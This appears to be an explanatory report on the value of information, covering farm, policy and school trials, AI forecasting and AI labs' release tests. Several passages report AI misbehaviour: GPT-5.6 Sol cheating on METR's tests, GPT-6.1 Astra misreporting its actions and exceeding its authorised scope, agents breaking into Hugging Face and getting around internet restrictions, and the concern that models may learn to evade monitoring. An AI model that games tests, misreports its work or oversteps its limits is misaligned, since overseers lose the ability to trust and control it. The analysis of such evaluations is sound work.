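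In July 2026, Anthropic reported that monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company had found no sandbagging. This is some evidence against widespread sandbagging, to the extent that the monitoring would have caught it. OpenAI acknowledges in its material on GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits what it can conclude from its alignment tests, and reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

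### Outside testers and a score with three values

An outside tester has less reason than a developer to choose an easy test or hide a bad result, but it faces the same problem if the system responds to the test. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test or breaking the rules of a task. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up.

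| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The model's ranking depends on which one is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is almost seven working weeks.

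METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion therefore seems to rest mostly on what METR would have believed without the time horizon test.

The evaluation also shows the limits of an outside tester's independence. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood that the staff were checking only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An outside tester can also decline to give a verdict. Heidari and colleagues describe one that would not assess a frontier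 model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned being tested.

METR took some reassurance from the model's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch something worse. It added that it might become *more* worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Under Bayes' rule, passing a test can be evidence of danger if unsafe systems are more likely to pass. Suppose 10% of systems are unsafe, and a test flags 10% of safe systems but only 5% of unsafe ones, because the unsafe ones are better at hiding. A pass would then raise the probability that a system was unsafe from 10% to 10.5%. METR thinks that ruling out such hiding requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a traditional test before release doesn't provide.

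## Experiments on whether information changes decisions and outcomes

The standard way to calculate a test's value is to assume that the decision-maker sees the result, interprets it correctly and picks the best action, but people often don't do all three. For information to help, it has to reach someone, change what they believe and lead them to act differently, and the new action has to turn out better than the old one would have. If each of the four steps succeeds for 70% of the people who get that far, the information helps only 24% of its intended audience.

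Researchers have tested parts of this chain with Indian farmers, Brazilian mayors, US cities and Wisconsin schools.

### Randomising who gets the information

Researchers choose at random which farmers get a forecast. Comparing farmers who choose to use forecasts with those who don't would be misleading, because farmers who look for forecasts may also have more land, education or savings. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in land, skill and beliefs, so any later difference too large to be chance comes from the forecast.

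The difference in outcomes between the group that receives the forecast and the control group is the practical counterpart of the expected value of sample information (EVSI), but it can be negative because it includes the effects of people's mistakes. The control group still uses what it already knows, so the trial measures what the forecast adds to that knowledge.

### Splitting the effect by what people expected

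Suppose three farmers must decide how much to plant before they know when the rains will come. An early monsoon means a longer growing season, so a farmer who expects one plants more. A forecast then correctly predicts an average monsoon, for which the best area is 2 hectares. Planting 1 hectare too much or too little loses a farmer \$100, and the loss grows with the square of the error.

| Farmer expected | Planned area | Area after the forecast | Change | Gain |
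|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | 3 | 2 | −1 | \$100 |
| Average monsoon | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Late monsoon | 1 | 2 | +1 | \$100 |
| Average of the three | 2 | 2 | 0 | \$67 |

Two of the farmers changed their plans because of the forecast and gained from it, but a researcher who looked only at the average area planted would conclude that the farmers had ignored it. To see this response, researchers have to ask everyone what they expect before giving one group the information, then compare people with similar expectations across the two groups. Increases and decreases in planting can cancel out in the average, but the gains don't, because cutting back after bad news and expanding after good news both help. Averaging across everyone therefore makes sense for the effect on welfare but not for the effect on planting.

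Farmers can also benefit without fully believing the forecast. A farmer who moves only a quarter of the way from 3 hectares to 2 reduces the loss from \$100 to \$56 and so gets 44% of the possible gain.

### A monsoon forecast in 250 villages

Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, ran such an experiment in the Indian state of Telangana in 2022. They estimate from past harvests that a monsoon three weeks late reduces rice yields by 2% to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2% to 8.6%. Farmers must choose their land and crops before they know when the monsoon will arrive, and few get weather information from official sources.

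The researchers randomly chose 100 villages to receive a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive, 50 to be offered insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 to receive neither. About five households in each village took part. The forecast was made by a climate institute in Potsdam and came about 40 days before the monsoon. When tested on the years 1965 to 2015, it was right about 73% of the time.

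Before offering the forecast, the researchers asked each farmer to spread ten beans across two-week periods to show when they thought the monsoon would come. Some farmers expected it up to four weeks earlier than others. Even without the forecast, farmers in the control villages who expected a later monsoon invested less.

The forecast correctly predicted an average monsoon. When the researchers asked again a few weeks later, people in the forecast villages were wrong about the monsoon's date by an average of about seven days, compared with ten in the control villages, a 26% smaller error. Beliefs in the insurance villages were no more accurate than in the control villages, which suggests that the forecast, not the researchers' visits, caused the change.

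The researchers then divided farmers into three equal groups by their priors. The table compares farmers in forecast villages with control farmers who had similar priors.

| | Expected early monsoon (bad news) | Expected average monsoon | Expected late monsoon (good news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22% | −3% | +21% |
| Spending on inputs | −9% | −4% | +31% |
| Chance of planting a cash crop | +2 points | +5 points | +17 points |
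| Amount harvested | −25% | −16% | +22% |
| Farm profit | −\$401 | −\$119 | −\$65 |
| Chance of owning a non-farm business | +6 points | +1 point | −5 points |
| Profit from non-farm business | +\$80 | +\$17 | −\$44 |

Farmers who got good news expanded, and those who got bad news used less land. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant for land, input spending and cash crops, but the average change in land across all three groups is less than 2%. Non-farm business seems to have moved in the opposite direction to farming, as it would if farmers substituted one for the other, but only 14% of control households had such a business and the estimates are imprecise.

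(The original plan was to split farmers into two groups. The researchers changed this to three after finding that about 40% of farmers already expected the monsoon within the dates in the forecast. An analysis that doesn't use groups at all gives similar results.)

Farmers who got good news planted more but didn't earn more from their farms. This result is hard to interpret because floods hit many villages in July, and farmers who had spent more on their crops had more to lose. Among the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, those with good news harvested 57% more than similar control farmers and earned about \$500 more, although the profit estimate could easily be due to chance. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

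The floods don't explain the results for farmers who got bad news. If these farmers had only given up unprofitable planting, their farm profits should have risen. Instead, they fell by \$401, and higher business profits offset only a fifth of that. Both estimates are imprecise enough that the true changes could be zero.

Burlig and colleagues expected the forecast to improve welfare whatever a farmer had previously believed, so they estimated its average effect on welfare across all farmers. Food consumption per person rose by 7%. An index of food, other spending, assets, livestock and savings rose by 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 for an irrigation scheme in Rwanda that cost far more. The index rose by 0.14 for farmers who received bad news, 0.05 for those who received good news and not at all for those whose expectations were already right. This fits the theory, but the evidence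 is fragile because the overall gain in the index is only just significant (p = 0.048), and the gain in food consumption is no longer significant after a correction for testing five outcomes.

The experiment also tested only one forecast, which was correct, whereas EVSI averages over all the forecasts farmers might receive. If the forecast is wrong 27% of the time, farmers who follow it may do worse in those years than they would have without it. The forecast helps on average only if the loss in a wrong year is less than 2.7 times the gain in a right one. A trial would have to run for several years to measure both the gain and the loss.

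Farmers' bids for a forecast are a poor substitute for such trials, because a farmer who expects to hear the forecast from a neighbour has little reason to pay for it. When the researchers had farmers bid, the bids were low, but this doesn't show that the forecast has little value.

Farmers' prior expectations also affected how they responded to insurance. Insurance raised investment by 0.24 standard deviations among those who expected an early monsoon and 0.17 among those who expected an average one, but had no clear effect among those who expected a late one. Farmers who expect a poor season have little reason to plant more, even with insurance. An accurate forecast might therefore make insurance more effective in years when farmers wrongly expect a poor season.

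J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials on poverty, reports in *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* that the trial's findings have helped inform government decisions to expand the forecasts.

### Mayors who learn about research

Unlike farmers, who live off their own harvests, officials may gain or lose little personally from choosing a better policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on whether research changes what Brazilian officials believe and do.

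In the first experiment, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own municipality. They could then use tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to buy the result of a real trial. On average, they were willing to give up tickets worth about \$36. The researchers set the price at zero for most officials so that they could also study those who weren't willing to pay.

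On average, officials moved their guesses about 30% of the way towards the result, though about a quarter didn't move at all. They gave larger trials more weight, but the increase was smaller than Bayes' rule would suggest. If precision depends only on sample size, the weight on a result relative to the prior should grow in proportion to the sample. A trial in Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, but officials gave it only 1.8 times as much weight. The researchers can't tell whether officials trusted the large trial too little or the small one too much.

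The second experiment tracked the effects of information as far as action. At a national convention, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their sample to a 45-minute session about trials in which reminder letters had led more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Attending raised the chance that a municipality was using reminders 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points, compared with a rate of 32% in the control group.

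The evidence for the last link comes from earlier trials, including one in Peru where simple letters raised tax compliance by 10%. If letters work equally well in Brazil, the whole chain for every 1,000 invitations looks like this:

| Link | Municipalities |
|---|---|
| Invited | 1,000 |
| Mayor attends | 379 |
| Uses reminders because the mayor attended | 38 |

Compliance would rise by 10% in those 38 municipalities, or by about 0.4% on average across all 1,000. That may still justify the cost of a short session and some letters. The researchers chose letters partly because they are cheap and easy to send, so research on a more expensive policy might lead to fewer changes.

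The session didn't increase the use of another common policy, financial incentives to pay on time, which counts against the explanation that it worked only by drawing attention to unpaid taxes. Hjort and colleagues accept that recommending the letters without evidence might have had a similar effect. Testing this would require a third group of mayors who hear only the recommendation.

### Cities that ran their own trials

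*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up on 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to how governments communicate with residents. The cities adopted a tested change in only 27% of cases, even though evidence from an official's own city should be more persuasive than a trial abroad. The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which changes they adopted.

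The weak effect of evidence on adoption matters more than the low adoption rate, because a trial is valuable only if its result affects what the city does. In a hypothetical example, cities test 100 messages. Half raise residents' response rate by 4 percentage points, and the other half have no effect.

| What the cities adopt | Messages adopted | Total gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 27 messages, whatever the results | 27 | 54 |
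| 27 of the messages that worked | 27 | 108 |
| Every message that worked | 50 | 200 |

In the first row, the trials add nothing, because the cities could have picked 27 messages without testing any. If the cities used the results to choose, they would double the gain without adopting more messages.

The strongest predictor of adoption was whether a city had tested the change in a message it was already sending. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. A city that improves the wording of an existing letter can easily keep the new wording, but one that tests a new letter has to find a way to keep sending it. Nobody randomly assigned cities to test existing or new messages, so the two kinds of trial may differ in other ways. Still, a city that wants to use its results has good reason to work out before the trial who would keep sending the message.

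These findings seem to conflict with those from Brazil, possibly because the two studies make different comparisons. Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who heard about research with mayors who didn't, while DellaVigna and colleagues compared strong results with weak ones. Officials might respond to an idea that comes with evidence while paying little attention to how good the evidence is. The Brazilian officials' limited response to sample size fits this explanation. The timing may also have helped in Brazil, because the mayors attended the session shortly before starting a four-year term.

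### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

A forecast can also reach the right people and be fairly accurate without clearly improving outcomes. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave its public schools yearly predictions of each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. The system used more than 40 facts about each student to label their risk of not graduating as low, moderate or high. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined its predictions for about 215,000 eighth-grade students.

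The system ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk.

The probabilities themselves were less reliable because they understated students' chances of graduating, especially for White students. In groups where 80% of students graduated, White students had predicted chances of about 35% and other students about 60%. A school that first helped the students with the lowest predicted chances would therefore have put White students ahead of others who were equally likely to graduate.

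Perdomo and colleagues estimated whether the warnings helped by comparing students just either side of the cut-off between two risk labels. Students whose adjusted score was just below 78.5% were labelled high-risk, and those just above it were labelled moderate-risk. Students this close to the cut-off are almost alike, so the comparison works much like a randomised trial of the label.

| Change in label | Effect on graduation rate | 95% interval |
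|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |

An increase of 4.8 points would be a large benefit for a label, about equal to the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are compatible with no benefit. The researchers would need about four times as many students near the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4.8-point effect. The comparison also provides little evidence about students far below the cut-off, who may need help most.

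Earlier randomised trials of similar systems were not much more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in 73 schools with about 38,000 students, in which roughly half of the schools adopted a warning system. After a year, slightly fewer students in those schools were often absent, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades. The schools also found the system hard to put into practice. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether more students would graduate.

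### Why accuracy added little

The results may have been weak because schools can know which students are at risk without knowing how to help them. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that the state gave them no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores. Schools may also have lacked the staff or money to help the students they identified.

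Perdomo and colleagues also argue that facts about a student's school and district predict dropout almost as well as the full set of data, a point that would apply even if effective help were available. Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated by income, and within a school, test scores and other individual facts are only weakly related to graduation. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts.

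Adding individual data makes the predictions slightly more accurate, but that may not lead to better decisions. Suppose tutoring raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. Tutoring 1,000 such students produces 50 more graduates, whether their chances were 60% or 80%. In that case, schools only need to avoid tutoring students who would almost certainly graduate anyway, and choosing students by school and district is enough for that.

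The conclusion depends on tutoring working about equally well for all these students. If it worked much better for those at the highest risk, individual scores would be more valuable. No trial in Wisconsin has compared the two ways of choosing students. The researchers also warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

### Which links each study tests

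The studies differ in how much of the chain they cover, so their results can't be read as competing estimates of the same effect.

| Study | Comparison | Links it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burlig and colleagues | Random offer of a forecast | Beliefs, actions and outcomes | Losses in years when the forecast is wrong |
| Hjort and colleagues, first experiment | Random choice of research result | Beliefs | Whether the new beliefs last or change policy |
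| Hjort and colleagues, second experiment | Random invitation to a session | Beliefs and actions | Whether tax compliance rose, and whether evidence was necessary |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | Strong and weak results, new and existing messages | Actions | What cities would have done without a trial |
| Perdomo and colleagues | Students just above and below a cut-off | Outcomes | What schools believed and did |

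Measuring only beliefs can make information look more useful than it is. The Brazilian officials changed their guesses within minutes, but in the second experiment, attending led only about one in ten mayors to adopt the policy. When researchers measure only outcomes, they can't tell which step failed if the result is disappointing. In Wisconsin, schools may have ignored the warnings, responded with help that didn't work, or helped students in ways that the data were too noisy to show.

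The right response depends on the explanation. If schools ignored the warnings, the state could change how it presents them, but if the help didn't work, even perfect predictions would be little use. The state did not systematically record what help students received. With such records, researchers could have compared students just above and below the cut-off to see whether a high-risk label led schools to do anything differently, without waiting four years for the students to graduate.

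## Forecasts and release tests in AI: which decisions they changed

It is harder to know what to ask a forecaster about AI than about the monsoon. Governments and companies want to know whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, but nobody can check a forecast of that in time to act on it. Forecasters therefore look for earlier events that would make a catastrophe seem more or less likely.

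### Choosing questions with conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, a paper for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of accuracy. Each person estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events, usually for three dates before 2100, that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. The events and the updated estimates form the branches of a tree.

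The team turned these events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each to help the team choose which deserved more thought. Superforecasters then gave careful forecasts on 13 of the 75 and on ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions with an answer due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .10).

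The result partly reflects how the questions were selected. The superforecasters who rated the final questions had also helped to filter the 75, while the team picked the platform questions for their popularity. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of interviews and filtering. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that platforms don't try to find questions that are informative about something else, so it isn't surprising that a deliberate search did better.

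### What "value of information" means here

The institute calls its measure of informativeness "value of information", but it differs from the quantity that Raiffa and Schlaifer defined. Let $U$ be extinction and $c$ the event in the question. The measure is

$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,D\big(P(U\mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U\mid \neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

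$$D(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

An answer can remove little uncertainty for someone who already thinks extinction very unlikely, so the institute expresses the result as a percentage of the most that any answer could provide, which is $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ with $p = P(U)$.

One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems will be keeping large numbers of people from accessing their money, voting, moving freely, using the internet or getting certain housing and jobs. One superforecaster put the chance of this at 0.5% and the risk of extinction at 0.1%. If the event happened, the superforecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 10%. To be consistent, they would have to lower it to about 0.05% if the event didn't happen.

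| Answer | Chance | Risk of extinction afterwards | $D$ | Chance × $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5% | 10% | 0.3666 | 0.00183 |
| No | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |

The total is 0.00198. The maximum for someone who starts at 0.1% is 0.00791, so the question scores 25% of the maximum.

The formula contains no action and no payoff. Suppose a government shares this forecaster's beliefs and could remove the risk completely by adopting a costly measure. Whether the question is useful then depends on how high the risk must be for the measure to be worth adopting.

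| Risk at which the measure is worthwhile | Without the answer | After "yes" | After "no" | Value as a share of EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt | 0 |
| 0.1% | Either | Adopt | Don't adopt | 50% |
| 1% | Don't adopt | Adopt | Don't adopt | 45% |
| 20% | Don't adopt | Don't adopt | Don't adopt | 0 |

The question scores 25% in all four rows because the forecaster's beliefs move by the same amount in each. But it has no value to a government that would adopt the measure at a risk of 0.02%, or to one that would wait until the risk reached 20%. For a government whose threshold is between these, the question is worth about half as much as knowing the truth, if the measure is still available when the answer arrives.

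The score equals the question's value under log loss, so it averages over every possible threshold and gives extra weight to those close to 0 or 1. A government has one threshold for each decision, so a question that ranks low on this score may still be the best one for a particular decision.

McCaslin and colleagues treat choosing the questions as the first stage of a longer process. In later stages, forecasters would estimate how much particular policies reduce the risk, and policymakers would say whether the results were useful. Those stages could supply the actions and payoffs that the trees lack. The links in the trees also don't have to be causal. A forecaster may become more worried about extinction after an AI system does something alarming because the event is evidence of how dangerous AI is, so preventing that event wouldn't necessarily make extinction less likely.

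### How much weight the ratings can bear

The example above is extreme and has a large effect on the results. The eight superforecasters' scores for that question averaged 3.55% of the maximum, the highest score for 2030. One of them gave it 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Replacing the question's score with the average of those seven would cut the headline ratio from nine to roughly six. McCaslin and colleagues chose to keep such answers because one unusual person in a small sample may represent a real group in a larger population.

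The value of a question also depends on whose beliefs it is meant to change. Experts concerned about AI risk rated the question "Will an aligned general AI exist by 2070?" at 14.7% of the maximum, while superforecasters, who were mostly sceptical, rated it at 0.37%. Only four to six experts rated each question.

Whether harm from AI raises or lowers a forecaster's estimate of risk can depend on the details. In the experts' ratings, extinction became about 1.9 times as likely if AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in another study, concerned participants expected to become less worried after a series of incidents in which AI killed many people or did great damage, mostly because they thought society would respond. The institute suggests that the wording or the small number of experts who answered may explain the difference.

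All of these scores rely on people's predictions about their own future beliefs. Two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk between July 2023 and early 2024, before any of the questions had an answer. The institute wants to start checking in 2030 whether forecasters update as they said they would.

### Why the questions settled little of the disagreement

The other study was *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. During the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants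 said the arguments in the project weren't the reason their estimates changed.

The groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would reduce their disagreement. The institute measures this with the "value of discrimination", which is how far apart two people are now minus how far apart they expect to be once they know the answer. It is negative if they expect the answer to move them further apart. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, one of the top questions was expected to close 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, about 5%.

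A single question that closed most of the gap between two people's estimates would be surprising. Each person's estimate already averages over the answers they expect, so a sceptic who thought the evidence in 2030 would probably be alarming should be alarmed now. A question can bring two people much closer on average only if they disagree about its likely answer or what the answer would mean.

But people may not need to agree on the probability to agree on a decision. Both groups should already support a precaution that is worthwhile at any risk above 0.05%, while they disagree about one that is worthwhile only above 5% and would probably still disagree in 2030. The groups were also much closer on a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The disagreement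 about 2100 might hardly matter to someone choosing a policy to prevent those harms.

### The dispute over funding

In 2026, a forecaster who had spent about a year at the top of Manifold's rankings argued that effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, should stop funding forecasting. He estimated that the movement's donors had put close to \$100 million into the field, including platforms, tournaments and research. He accepted that this might have been a reasonable bet on a large benefit, but said that donors who make such bets have to stop when the benefit doesn't appear. He said charities could point to hens freed from cages and malaria deaths prevented, but he saw no case in which a forecast had demonstrably improved an important decision. He added that if forecasts were so useful, money would be going to teams that answer important questions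 instead of to more platforms.

The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that many of the decisions were confidential. He said that the institute had advised senior US national security officials and that its work had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models' capabilities. In his main public example, predictions from a forecasting tournament partly inspired the funder Coefficient Giving to invite grant proposals for better benchmarks. Participants had predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, and that progress on them would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact.

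He also thought that critics should instead compare forecasting research to the work of think tanks and of organisations that publish data, such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are widely spread and hard to trace. He did agree with critics that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated progress in AI, and that the field still struggled to make forecasts that fit the choices policymakers face.

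The benchmark example is evidence that a forecast affected a decision, which is more than the critic conceded. It doesn't show how much the forecast influenced the decision, or whether the benchmarks did more good than other uses of the money would have. The confidential cases might be stronger evidence, but outsiders can't assess them. Another commenter objected that people in the field assume their influence is good. A forecast can also make a decision worse, and one critic thought superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have done so.

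A researcher connected with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, said she didn't know of any randomised trials but was working on one. In the meantime, she suggested roughly estimating what share of organisations' spending is informed by forecasts and how much the forecasts improve it. She was confident that organisations with some interest in forecasts spend more than \$100 billion a year between them, though she expected most to do nothing substantive with the forecasts. If forecasts informed 1% of that spending, for example, they would have to make that \$1 billion about 10% more effective to repay \$100 million in a year. The critic doubted that people can estimate such small shares reliably.

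A funder could get better evidence from its own decisions. Its staff would first write down their plan for each grant, then see forecasts for a randomly chosen half of the grants. If staff changed 5% of their plans without a forecast and 15% with one, about 140 grants in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The funder would then have to follow the grants to find out whether the changes were improvements.

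That would work for a foundation that makes hundreds of similar grants, but not for AI companies' safety policies, because there are only a few of them. For those policies, an independent reviewer with access to the confidential record could check whether the company had a plan before the forecast, what it did afterwards and what other evidence arrived at the same time. The \$100 million is already spent, so a donor should ask what the next grant to forecasting would change, which may be more or less than the average so far.

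### A model that OpenAI didn't release

AI developers run tests before each major release, so there are more decisions to examine. A test result made a difference only if the developer would have acted differently on another result. Outsiders can't directly observe what the developer would have done, but they can look for a plan made before the result.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release in late September over safety concerns. According to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026), the model behaved more deceptively in the company's own tests than its predecessor had. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

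OpenAI judged the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to be its best model so far at staying within authorised scope, and released it in early September. The company thus made opposite decisions within a month after opposite results, which is what we would expect if results determined releases.

Other things had changed that month, however. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after an agent got around internet restrictions, and faced a Senate hearing and a lawsuit seeking to stop new releases without outside safety checks. These pressures may have led OpenAI to apply a stricter standard, so a model with the same results might have passed in August. The results probably still mattered, because without them the company would have had little reason to single out honesty and scope.

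OpenAI also gave up less by holding the model back than a developer with no other product would have. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, and OpenAI plans to keep GPT-6.1's base model for further training. In the release example, releasing a safe system gains 10. If the developer already has a similar product and the new one would add only 2, the decision threshold falls from a 4.76% chance of danger to about 1%, so a fairly mild warning is enough to stop a release.

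This evidence doesn't show whether the company was right to shelve the model. Nobody outside the company will see how the model would have behaved in use, so outsiders can't tell from its record whether the tests prevented harm or raised a false alarm.

### A model released with restrictions

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra changed how the company released the model, but apparently not its decision to release it. In August, OpenAI said Astra might reach the Critical level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the company paused some work on the model but said it would eventually release it. This may have been the first public case of a leading AI company slowing work on a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

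A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra later got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws during that test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a protected operating system.

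On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow within days. OpenAI restricted the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

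A developer that can release a model with restrictions must weigh its options differently from one that can only release the model or hold it back. In an example with invented payoffs, there is a 50% chance that a model has the dangerous capability.

| | Dangerous capability | No dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Release without restrictions | −200 | 10 |
| Release with restrictions | 5 | 7 |
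| Hold | 0 | 0 |

Without a test, the developer should release with restrictions, for an expected payoff of 6. A perfect test would raise that to 7.5, because the developer could drop the restrictions from harmless models, so a test is worth at most 1.5. If the developer could only release freely or hold, it would hold without a test, and a perfect test would be worth 5. Good safeguards make a capability test less valuable because the developer loses less by not knowing whether a model is harmless.

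But the case for the restricted release depends on the safeguards working. If they fail with probability $f$ on a dangerous model, at a loss of 200, the restricted release is worth $6 - 102.5f$, and holding is better once $f$ is above about 6%. A test of the safeguards could then stop the release even when a test of the capability couldn't. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% is not an estimate of $f$, because classifiers and monitoring might catch some of those requests, while a determined attacker could keep trying until one got through.

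As a precaution, OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development when it thought the model *might* be Critical, and much of the work on safeguards was under way by the time it was sure. The later tests would have changed OpenAI's decisions most if they had cleared the model, because OpenAI could then have lifted restrictions that it says sometimes get in the way of legitimate work.

### Acting before the evidence is in

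The same reasoning applies to the High level, one step below Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. It treated the model as High as a precaution, without having established that the model had reached that level.

Suppose the safeguards for a High model would block legitimate use worth 2 units and prevent a loss of 98 units if the model is as capable as feared. The safeguards are worthwhile if the chance that the model is that capable is above about 2%. A test that could move the developer's estimate from 30% to anywhere between 5% and 90% would not change the decision, because even 5% is above that threshold. Only a test that could lower the estimate below about 2% would be worth running for this purpose. A precautionary classification may therefore be sensible even though no test result changed it.

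Some of OpenAI's largest changes followed an incident rather than the result of a planned test. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer. It restarted one large run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. The agents did the damage during an evaluation, before any decision about release, so a test just before release is too late to prevent this kind of harm.

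OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) also has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating the model's use on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. Both could be valuable, but while the evaluation has a consequence set in advance, someone still has to decide what predicted rate of misbehaviour would be too high.

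Counting cancelled releases would be a poor way to measure how often tests change decisions. If a developer would hold every model unless it passed, each pass changes the decision, but the public sees only a normal release. A developer that would release regardless has the same public record until a model fails. The public could tell the two apart if developers preregistered which results would lead them to release, restrict or hold a model.

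### Whether AI models ask for safety evidence

As AI agents take on more work, some may decide for themselves whether to run a check before acting. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, September 2026) tested how models make this choice, using a benchmark called SAFE. Each model played a professional, such as a hospital's clinical director, who had to decide whether to deploy an AI system. It could ask for a safety report first or deploy at once. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and halting earned nothing.

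Tafveez varied the chance that the report would reveal a problem, how serious the problem would be, what the report cost and how the prompt described it, and ran each model five times on each of the 900 resulting scenarios. When the prompt named a report and offered it directly, Claude Opus 4.8 requested it 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3 48%.

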